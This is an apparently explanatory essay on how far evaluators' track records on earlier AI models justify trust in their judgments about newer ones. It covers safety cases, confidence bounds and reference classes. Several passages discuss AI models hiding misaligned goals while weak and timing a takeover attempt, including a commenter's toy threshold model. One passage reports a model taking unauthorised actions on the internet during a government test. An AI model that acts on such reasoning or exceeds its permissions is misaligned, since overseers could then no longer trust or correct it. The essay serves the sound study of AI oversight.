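# Whether assessors' accuracy on earlier AI models validates their judgment about the next

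## What assessors of AI models do and what their records show

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, must decide before each release whether the model is safe enough to use, and for what purposes. Tests inform the decision, but someone has to interpret them. An assessor is any person, team, method or AI system that judges what a model can do or how it will behave. A call is a judgment definite enough to be scored later, either as right or wrong or by the size of its error. An assessor's track record is all of its scored calls, including the wrong ones.

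How far an assessor's accuracy on earlier AI models supports a judgment about the next one is an open question. People tend to trust an assessor with a good record as they would a weather forecaster with one, but the atmosphere is much the same every year, whereas a new generation of AI models arrives every few months, often with greater abilities, different training and new uses. Most of the correct judgments in an assessor's record therefore concern models that have since had successors. How much they support a judgment about a new model depends on how the assessor reached them.

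### Who judges frontier models

Developers do much of the assessing themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes system cards, which report a model's test results. Since 2025 it has also published risk reports, which give its arguments about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Outside organisations check some of this work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has access close to an employee's, and the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work as evaluators.

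Governments also assess models. In a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model was running without its cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In the United States, the White House has finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

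These assessors see very different amounts of information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the company's internal report alone, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, points out that until recently external teams often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test comes too late for problems that arise while the company's staff are using an earlier version. An assessor's record of reviewing company reports is weak evidence of how well the same people would find a fault in a half-trained model.

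### Safety cases and the judgment inside them

Many of these judgments end up in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from engineering. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), it entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and spread to other industries where a failure can kill people. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

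A safety case consists of a claim, for instance that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, evidence such as test scores and monitoring logs, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI framework that listed evidence for the cyberattack claim but had no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, readers have to trust that the evidence is enough.

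Their broader criticism bears more directly on track records. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. Safety cases for AI mostly come after development and rest on the developer having looked for problems in the finished model and found none. If so, the case is only as good as the search, which is a reason to care far more about the record of whoever did the search than one would with an engine.

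Interpreting test results takes expert judgment. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must hold before a model's failure on a test shows that it is harmless. The assessor must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be ones that any dangerous model would pass. The assessor must also have drawn out the model's full ability, since a clumsy setup would draw out only part of it. Experts have to judge whether each condition holds, usually without data that would settle it.

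When data are sparse, risk analysts sometimes use expert judgment as evidence, asking specialists to estimate probabilities directly in a practice called expert elicitation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends following a formal protocol, training the experts to match their stated probabilities to how often events happen, and using a varied panel so that individual biases average out.

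In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to measure the model's ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found many problems with the survey. On the key question, whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five respondents initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

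METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic's conclusion looks correct and will be recorded as a success, even though the reviewers thought the survey behind it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Scoring only the conclusion would therefore give the survey method too much credit.

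Judgments also vary in difficulty from one model to the next, and getting easy ones right does little to prepare assessors for a close one. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### From the record to the next model

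The inference from past accuracy to present trust has this form:

1. The assessor was right about models 1 to *n*.
2. Model *n*+1 is relevantly similar to models 1 to *n*.
3. So the assessor's judgment about model *n*+1 deserves weight.

Step 1 is bookkeeping, though it is easy to make mistakes in it. Step 2, the subject here, is a claim about a model that nobody has finished studying, and the assessor's past successes do nothing to establish it.

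Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, uses reasoning of this kind in what the company calls a continuity argument. Roughly, the argument is that earlier Claude models could not reliably hide harmful goals across heavy use, so if they had been pursuing such goals, someone should have seen warning signs, and nobody did. On this argument, the company's way of building models therefore tends to produce models without such goals, and the new model comes from a broadly similar process. The conclusion is about the model rather than the assessor, so this is not quite the inference above. But it needs the same step 2, and it also needs the assessors to have been right about the earlier models, because they made the judgment that there were no warning signs.

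Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than earlier jumps. It used experience with prior models again in Claim 3.1 of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), to argue that severe and pervasive misalignment (behaviour or goals at odds with what the developer intends) was unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its newest models. The report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which is one way step 2 could fail.

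Outside reviewers also draw on experience with earlier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning that doesn't show up in Anthropic's evaluations, but calls this unlikely, citing the model's limited capabilities and "experience with previous models".

The report that METR was reviewing is unusual in making step 2 explicit. Anthropic (2025) wrote its argument about Opus 4 so that it could extend to later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles, and stated the conditions under which a later model would qualify. Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which followed within months, did not. Stating in advance where a conclusion stops applying is useful even if the limit is wrong, because others can then dispute it. Even then, it is hard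 to decide which past cases should count as similar and how much of a record to discount when the similarity is partial.

### What an unbroken record proves when nothing changes

Suppose step 2 holds completely, so that the next model is one more draw from the same population as the earlier ones and the assessor works exactly as before. How much would a perfect record then establish?

Let *p* be the assessor's true accuracy, the share of such calls it would get right in the long run. If the calls are independent, the chance of *n* correct calls in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. The lowest accuracy still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

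*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five correct calls out of five, this gives 0.55. An assessor whose true accuracy was below 55% would get all five right less than one time in twenty, so statisticians treat only accuracies from 55% to 100% as plausible. The table gives this lower bound for longer records and for records with one mistake, where the calculation is similar but must allow for the mistake falling on any of the *n* calls.

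| Number of calls | Lower bound on accuracy, all correct | Lower bound on accuracy, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 93 | 97% | 95% |

An assessor needs 59 correct calls in a row to show that they are right at least 95% of the time. If they miss one, they need 93 calls in total. Showing at least 99% accuracy would take 299 correct calls in a row.

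No assessor of frontier models has made nearly that many whole-model safety calls. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators might gain confidence in their forecasts by building a track record, but that no such records existed yet, and that too few model generations might remain to build one before models became dangerous. Some records have since begun. Anthropic published at least four risk assessments of the kind described above between October 2025 and August 2026. If four calls were all correct, the lower bound on accuracy would be 47%.

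The calculation also overstates the evidence from the record, because it treats the calls as independent. Touzet and colleagues warn about this assumption in risk estimates generally. In their example, attackers learn from their first hundred failures against a phishing detection system, so their next attempt is not independent of the earlier ones. Calls about AI models are often linked because the models are similar. Five models from one company may share most of their training methods, and a blind spot in the assessor's tests that affects one of them probably affects all five. The five calls are then right or wrong together, so they count as closer to one case than five. For the same reason, making thirty small predictions about each model instead of one large one adds evidence, but less than thirty times as much.

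### How a good record can mislead

Even a long record can be nearly worthless if the calls were easy. Suppose 19 of every 20 releases cause no serious harm. Someone who calls every model safe without examining any will be right 95% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little until it is compared with what a naive baseline, a rule like this one that needs no expertise, would have scored on the same cases.

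Accuracy can rank a worse assessor above a better one. Suppose one of 20 releases is harmful. An assessor who catches it but raises two false alarms gets 18 right, or 90%, while someone who calls every model harmless without examining any gets 95%. Almost anyone would prefer the first assessor. Scoring harmful and harmless cases separately avoids this problem, but the 20 releases then provide only one case for the most important question, whether the assessor notices a dangerous model. With one correct call out of one, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the assessor's detection rate is 5%.

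Assessors' records are least informative about their judgments of catastrophic risk. Twenty releases in a row would pass without catastrophe 82% of the time if each carried a 1% chance of one, and 99.8% of the time if each carried a 0.01% chance. That outcome is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk, although the risk is a hundred times smaller. If an assessor says "very low" twenty times and no catastrophe follows, the assessor and outside observers have almost no evidence about which of the two risk levels was the real one.

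Luck is a separate problem, and it grows with the number of people making calls. Suppose 64 assessors each make six calls by flipping a coin. Each has a one in 64 chance of getting all six right, so on average one of them ends up with a perfect record. Journalists or officials who look for the assessor with the best record will find that one, and nothing in the six calls will show whether the record came from luck or skill. The assessor's next six calls can show the difference, provided that everyone agreed beforehand whose calls to count, because a coin-flipper's chance of a second perfect run is still one in 64.

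The same selection can happen within a single assessor's record if its embarrassing judgments never become public. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's reviews of its February and August 2026 risk reports. METR says nothing was redacted from either review, so there is no sign of selection there, but anyone counting reviews published under such terms has to rely on assurances like this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. METR's terms have moved in that direction, and it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve it.

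When an assessor calls a model dangerous and the developer cancels the release, no one finds out whether the model would have done harm, so the judgment is never scored. Suppose an assessor judges 30 models. It calls ten dangerous, and the developers cancel those releases. It clears the other twenty, and one of those turns out to be harmful. The assessor was right on 19 of the 20 judgments that could be checked. Its accuracy across all 30 was 97% (29 of 30) if all ten cancelled models were dangerous, and 63% (19 of 30) if none were. The record alone cannot narrow that range. The problem is milder when the developer releases a model with extra safeguards after a warning. If no harm follows, either the warning was wrong or the safeguards worked.

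Use after release tests the judgment that a model is safe, but only against harm that someone notices. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle behave well, or misbehave only in ways no one notices, for many months after release, and that its good record would then not be sufficient evidence of alignment. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6 because it judges that they lack the ability to keep it up, which is itself an assessment of capability.

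An assessor's record of judgments that a model cannot do something is always provisional too. A success proves that a model has an ability, but after a failure somebody else may still get more out of it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the case of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. Another team then ran the same model with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and structures its work. It exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An assessor who had called the model incapable after the first test would have looked right until the second.

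### Scoring probabilities and measuring capability

Some of these problems shrink when assessors give probabilities instead of verdicts. An assessor is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that about 90% of the things it calls 90% likely come true. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with a perfect forecaster scoring 0 and someone who always answers 50% scoring 0.25.

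Suppose three assessors each state the chance that a release will be harmless, for ten releases of which nine prove harmless and one harmful. The first says 90% every time and scores (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.09. The second says 100% every time and scores (9 × 0² + 1²) ÷ 10 = 0.10. The third says 95% for the nine harmless models and 40% for the harmful one, and scores (9 × 0.05² + 0.4²) ÷ 10, or about 0.02. The first assessor is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases but shows no insight, since it only repeats the base rate. The third does show insight, because it gave the harmful model a much lower chance of being harmless. Skill should therefore again be measured as improvement on a naive baseline, which here is 0.09.

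The Anthropic staff survey could not have produced a score of this kind, because an answer of "below 50%" covers everything from near certainty that the model falls short to nearly even odds. METR recommended letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "below 1%". It had already advised Anthropic in 2025 to make more predictions about model performance in advance. Assessors can build a record much faster with such predictions than by waiting to see whether catastrophes happen.

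The capability measure that comes up most often is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of its four-hour tasks, so the tasks one could safely hand over to it are much shorter than four hours.

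A time horizon turns a vague judgment about the next model's capability into a number whose error can be measured. Suppose the last model had a horizon of four hours, an assessor predicts eight for the next, and the measured horizon is ten. The assessor's prediction is too low by a factor of 1.25, compared with 2.5 for the naive baseline of assuming no change from the last model. But if horizons had been doubling with each release, anyone extending the trend would also have predicted eight hours, so the assessor's smaller error would not show skill beyond following the trend.

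The judgment also has to specify how much effort testers will put into getting the model to perform well. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR agreed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, but thought it plausible that very expensive scaffolding, such as a vote over a thousand attempts, could make it reliable on many software tasks of an hour or more. Both could be right, but a scorer who didn't know which setup each had in mind would have to mark one of them wrong.

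## Which past cases count as evidence about the next model

An assessor who got 15 of 20 calls right has been accurate 75% of the time. Whether to expect 75% on the next call depends on how much it has in common with the earlier ones. A reference class is the set of past cases whose success rate one uses to estimate the chance of success in a new case. The logician John Venn discussed the problem of choosing a reference class in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic answer in 1949, but there is no general method for identifying a single correct class from limited data.

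### One case, many classes

Thorn illustrates the problem in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* by asking how likely a dachshund named Flint is to live to twelve. In Thorn's invented figures, 60% of small-breed dogs live that long but only 40% of boarhounds do, and a dachshund is both. Flint is also a brown dog and somebody's neighbour's dog, and each of those classes has its own survival rate.

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Someone with good figures for dachshunds should prefer them to figures for dogs in general, because the dachshund figures use more of what is known about Flint. Life insurers do much the same. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe an insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way, so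 the insurer has to include people who differ from her. It can choose them in many ways, each giving a different death rate.

Without figures for dachshunds, the rule gives no answer about Flint, because neither small-breed dogs nor boarhounds are the narrower class. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases. Thorn thinks a reasonable person could still put the probability between 40% and 60%, and *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* likewise argues that two overlapping classes often support an informative conclusion.

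The rule also fails when applied to the narrowest class containing a new AI model. That class contains only the new model, so it has no past members, and we know only that the assessor's success rate in it will be either 0% or 100%. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed treating such knowledge as a range from 0 to 1 and not letting a range that wide override better figures from a broader class. This makes the rule usable again, but the assessor must then go back to broader classes, which overlap as Flint's do.

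Kyburg also noticed that people can construct a class to get the answer they want. The class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve. Nobody would use that class to predict Flint's lifespan, but the equivalent in AI assessment is easier to miss. Suppose an evaluation team made three bad calls in 2024 and now presents only its record from 2025 onwards, saying it has since revised its methods. The revision may be a good reason to start the count there, and it is a much better one if the team announced the new starting date before it knew how the later calls would turn out.

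### The same 20 calls, sorted three ways

Suppose the assessor's 20 past calls were about whether a model could carry out a dangerous task, ten in hacking and ten in biology. The next call is about hacking. The developer trained the new model mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and intends it to work as an agent, acting on its own over long periods instead of chatting. The table groups the invented past calls by what they share with the new one.

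| Shared with the new case | Calls | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any call by this assessor | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Hacking | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Use as an agent | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Hacking and reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Hacking and use as an agent | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning and use as an agent | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All three | 0 | – | – |

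The 90% and 50% figures are both accurate, so people can quote whichever supports their view on relying on the assessor. Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle which figure to use. No past call shares all three features with the new model, and the classes that share two have at most three calls each, with accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. The classes that share one feature are larger, but they overlap. The remaining options are to make no judgment or to use the overall accuracy of 75%, which ignores everything known about the new model.

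Thorn's approach to Flint would suggest a range of 50% to 90%. But that range is reliable only if the difficulties don't add to each other. If reinforcement learning and use as an agent each make a model harder to judge, the assessor may do worse on a model with both than on a model with only one. Getting one right out of three is at least consistent with that.

The differences could also be luck. If the five errors had fallen at random among the 20 calls, at least four would have landed on the eight models trained by reinforcement learning about 6% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the training method matters than it looks, because there were three ways to sort the calls and an analyst could easily think of more. One way of sorting may stand out by chance, as with the 64 coin-flippers.

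### Degrees of belief

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't escape the problem of choosing a reference class. If he is right, an official who looks at the whole record, thinks about the new model and says, "I'm 80% sure the assessor is right", still faces that problem, even without naming a class.

On the most permissive view of subjective probability, people's degrees of belief only have to be consistent with each other. The official who is 80% sure that the assessor is right must be 20% sure that the assessor is wrong, but a colleague could just as consistently say 30% and 70%. Neither needs a reference class, but neither has given anyone else a reason to act on the number. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories of probability, because they leave it obscure why probability should guide anyone's decisions. A stricter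 view requires beliefs to fit the evidence, including known success rates. The official then has to say which success rates, and so has to choose a reference class after all.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on something. There is then no single probability that the assessor is right. The probability given that the call is about hacking can differ from the probability given that the model's training was mostly reinforcement learning, without contradiction. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which one to act on. Still, it is a good reason to write "90% on hacking calls" instead of "90%".

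### Whether more predictions would help

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions at once. They imagine two prediction rules that match the data on every class anyone has checked but often give very different answers. One rule might estimate an assessor's accuracy from the subject of the judgment, and the other from how the model was trained.

Their method uses the disagreement itself as a reference class:

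1. Collect the cases where the rules' predictions differ by more than some margin.
2. Separate the cases where the subject rule gives the higher figure from those where the training rule does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare both rules with what happened in that group. Their average predictions there are more than the margin apart, so the actual success rate must be more than half the margin away from at least one of them.
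4. Correct that rule, which lowers its Brier score, and start again.

Each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop. By then, the two rules rarely disagree by much. This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which classes matter.

Making the two rules agree takes a lot of data. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, if both rules start out fairly accurate, about 34,000 data points are enough to make them agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Hospitals and insurers can collect that many. In the invented record, the rules disagree most about hacking calls on models trained by reinforcement learning, where the subject rule gives 90% and the training rule gives 50%, but there is only one such call. Even an assessor who made 30 scored predictions about every new model would need more than 1,100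 models to reach 34,000.

A looser standard requires far less data. By the same formula, which is only a rough guide because it leaves out constant factors, about 265 data points would bring the rules within 20 points of each other on 80% of cases. An assessor making 30 predictions per model would reach that number after nine models. But the rules could still disagree by any amount on the remaining 20% of cases, and an unusual new model is the kind of case that might be among them.

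Some assessors, such as AI judges that check transcripts for signs of misbehaviour, can make thousands of judgments a day. But if all the transcripts come from two or three models, those judgments are good evidence of the judge's accuracy on those models and much weaker evidence of its accuracy on the next. The method Roth and Tolbert describe also assumes that the data come from the same population as the cases to be predicted, which is uncertain when a new generation of models arrives. They say the method doesn't resolve single predictions, and the decision to release a model is usually about one model.

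### What made the earlier calls right

There are too few past judgments to choose a reference class statistically, so it makes more sense to ask why the earlier judgments were right. The explanation has three parts: the cues the assessor used, the link between those cues and the outcome, and the feedback from which the assessor learned the link. On this proposal, a past case resembles the new one if the same cues are available and the same link holds. Without the feedback, there would be no grounds for thinking the assessor had learned the link.

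Psychologists have found that expertise depends on similar conditions. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors in expert judgment and Gary Klein its successes. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they largely agreed that skilled intuition needs stable relationships between cues and outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't meet them, however confident they feel. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, gives much the same requirements. Kahneman and Klein add that skill usually covers only part of a job. For example, an auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

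Applying these conditions to the 20 calls gives a reason to prefer one row of the table to another. Suppose the assessor made the nine correct hacking calls by watching models attempt long tasks and noticing that they lost track of their plans after about an hour. A real intrusion takes many hours, so a model that loses its plan can't finish one, however it was trained. Reinforcement learning may well produce a model that keeps to its plan for days, but the assessor would see that and change the call. The assessor's 90% accuracy on hacking calls is therefore the relevant figure.

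Suppose the assessor had relied on a written quiz about computer security. Among the earlier models, quiz scores and hacking ability rose together because larger models were better at both. But a developer who trains a model on practice intrusions can raise its hacking ability without changing its quiz score. The assessor would then see no sign of the change and make the same judgment as before. In that case, the record on hacking in general is nearly irrelevant, and the four out of eight on models trained by reinforcement learning deserves far more attention.

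Sometimes assessors were right even though the cues they used contributed nothing, as may have happened with Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. If the earlier models were far too weak to be dangerous, any method would have reached the right answer, so the record doesn't test whether the cues are linked to danger.

Assessors can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An evaluation team could be misled in a similar way. It reports a fault, the developer trains the model until it passes the team's own test, and everyone takes the pass as proof that the team found the fault and the developer removed it.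 But the model may only have stopped showing the fault on that test.

The proposal's weak point is that an explanation of past success is itself a guess. Roth and Tolbert note that people can justify a reference class with a theory of the mechanism, but still have to check the theory against data. Assessors also may not know which cues they rely on. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first tell researchers how they recognised infections. Detailed questions about particular cases eventually brought out a set of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Assessors of AI models could make their cues easier to identify by writing down, with every judgment, what they saw and why they thought it mattered. Others could then notice when a judgment was right for the wrong reason. The notes would also supplement numerical measures of shift (any difference between the cases in the record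 and the new one), which only cover features that somebody recorded.

### Whether the decisive step is like the earlier ones

The most disputed inference is from a model's good behaviour so far to its behaviour once it is powerful enough to take control from humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that experience with weaker systems isn't a reliable basis for this inference. They distinguish the period before AI can overpower humanity, when people survive their mistakes and learn from them, from the period after, when they don't. Assessors have made all their judgments so far in the first period.

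A strong argument against treating weak models' good behaviour as evidence about stronger ones is based on incentives. An AI system that would lose a fight with its developers has reason to behave well whatever its goals, because rebelling would only get it shut down or retrained. A system that would win has no such reason. Harmless models and hostile ones that can plan ahead should therefore both behave well while they are weak, so their good behaviour does little to distinguish them.

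Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks this picture is too binary. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he points out that capabilities have so far grown continuously, though exponentially, and that a takeover would require several of them, such as hacking and bioweapons skills, which are likely to mature at different times. Developers also give each generation somewhat more autonomy than the last. So assessors only have to generalise from models 1 through *n* to model *n*+1, rather than from today's assistants directly to a superintelligence.

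Barak also doubts that hostile models could stay hidden for long, because they would have to hide their intentions every time, and models do nothing else with perfect reliability. For assessors to see nothing, model *n* would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors and wait for model *n*+*k* to act. Barak instead expects a series of increasingly large failures well before one that kills everyone. Things could still go badly, since people might see all those failures and not fix the cause.

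Yudkowsky replied under the post that gradual progress doesn't remove the need to generalise from conditions where people can learn from failure to conditions where "failure kills the observer". Another commenter gave a toy example. Suppose an AI system's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will make an attempt when the estimate reaches 23%. Its behaviour would change suddenly even though its abilities grow smoothly. An assessor who predicted each day that the system would be safe the next day could be right many times in a row before making a fatal mistake.

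The commenter also considered a way to test such a system early. The company could trick it into overestimating its chances by five percentage points, so that it made its attempt on day 18. The company would learn a lot but run an 18% risk of losing control. If the system waited until it was 99% sure, the same trick would provoke an attempt with a 94% chance of success.

Barak answered that the example assumes a single system that cares only about escape and takeover. With many copies running at several companies, some attempts would probably be caught even if every copy calculated correctly. Barak also said that OpenAI's researchers had already seen some tendency in existing models to pursue covert goals. Another commenter raised what seems to me the harder case for Barak, in which models can hide their aims reliably above some capability level but can take over only at a much higher one.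 Researchers could then study only models that hide their aims badly, but would need methods that work on those that hide them well. Barak agreed that scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from its overseers, is among the hardest things to study, but still expects useful insights from current models, even if the insight is that the problem is getting worse.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Barak accepts that people will have to generalise to more dangerous systems and argues that they will be able to. MIRI's side gives present-day evidence some weight. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls current work "insufficient, not irrelevant". In response, the philosopher Will MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, especially if nearly human-level AI helps with the research. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for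 Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, makes a similar point in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review. She agrees that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, but says that the book set out to show that current techniques will necessarily fail, and that this is a much higher bar.

Collier and MacAskill have a good case against near-certainty of doom, but it doesn't show that assessors' track record is enough to justify a dangerous step. Evidence can be relevant and still be far too weak for that. The incentive argument applies to judgments about what a model would do if it could win. It applies much less to judgments about whether the next model can write a working exploit, because assessors have already seen models both fail and succeed at that.

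Barak's sequence of models also offers a test that both sides could use. At each generation, assessors can predict the next model's behaviour from the earlier ones and then check the prediction. Failures would be stronger evidence than successes. If predictions keep failing over small steps, they are unlikely to work over a large one, but even after ten successes in a row, the incentives could still change at the eleventh step.

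### Catastrophes without precedent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that any set of past cases can support a numerical estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They describe the lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder because it is less clear which past cases are comparable. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

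Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction from AI much further along this scale. Others have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

An assessor's success at predicting test scores gives little reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk. Similarly, if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections claimed, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record shouldn't make the claim more credible. Researchers can still study whether short-run accuracy correlates with long-run risk estimates.

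Even a very long track record might not show which forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts, compared using the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

A defender of past evidence could reply with Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of asteroids. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic impact without having observed one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. If AI failures grow gradually, as Barak expects, small ones might help estimate the risk of larger ones in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that asteroids are a purely physical system, while the unknowns about AI concern technology and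 governance, for which nobody has a comparable model. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the risk of a takeover can't be estimated from accidents, because a system capable of taking over has reason to behave differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize people who give high estimates, but low estimates need a basis too. If an official can't derive a 10% risk of extinction from past cases, nobody can derive a risk of one in a million from them either, including a developer whose earlier models all turned out to be safe.

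## Judging models more capable than those in the record

Most judgments about a new model are narrower than an estimate of extinction risk. An assessor reads the model's work and decides whether it is correct, or looks at test results and decides what the model can do. Greater capability makes both harder. A better model's mistakes are harder to spot, and it may solve even the hardest problems in a test, in which case the test can't measure the limit of its ability. The most detailed measurements of the resulting loss in accuracy are of AI judges, language models that grade the output of other models.

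### AI judges and better answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges trained on weaker models' answers could grade stronger models' answers. Nine open models attempted each problem 20 times. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, four models got 17% to 26% of their attempts right and the other five got 42% to 50%. The weaker four were generally older, so the two groups stand in for successive generations.

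Each test item was a problem with two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and the judge had to pick the right one. The order of the answers often affects a judge's choice, so each judge was given every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times. A judge choosing at random each time would score 25%.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and the larger Mistral-24B as judges, using three training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate written verdicts that reached the right conclusion. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a judge to favour a correct verdict over an incorrect one on the same pair. The third recipe combines the two. With each recipe, the researchers trained one version of each judge on weak models' answers and another on strong models' answers.

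They then defined two measures:

- *FutureProof* is the accuracy of a weak-trained judge on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak answers. A negative value means that the judge does worse on the stronger models.
- *RefreshAdvantage* is the accuracy of a strong-trained judge on strong answers minus that of a weak-trained judge on the same answers. It measures what retraining gains.

The table gives the raw accuracies, in percent, on mathematics problems that the judges had not seen in training.

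| Judge and recipe | Weak-trained, weak answers | Weak-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, weak answers | Strong-trained, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
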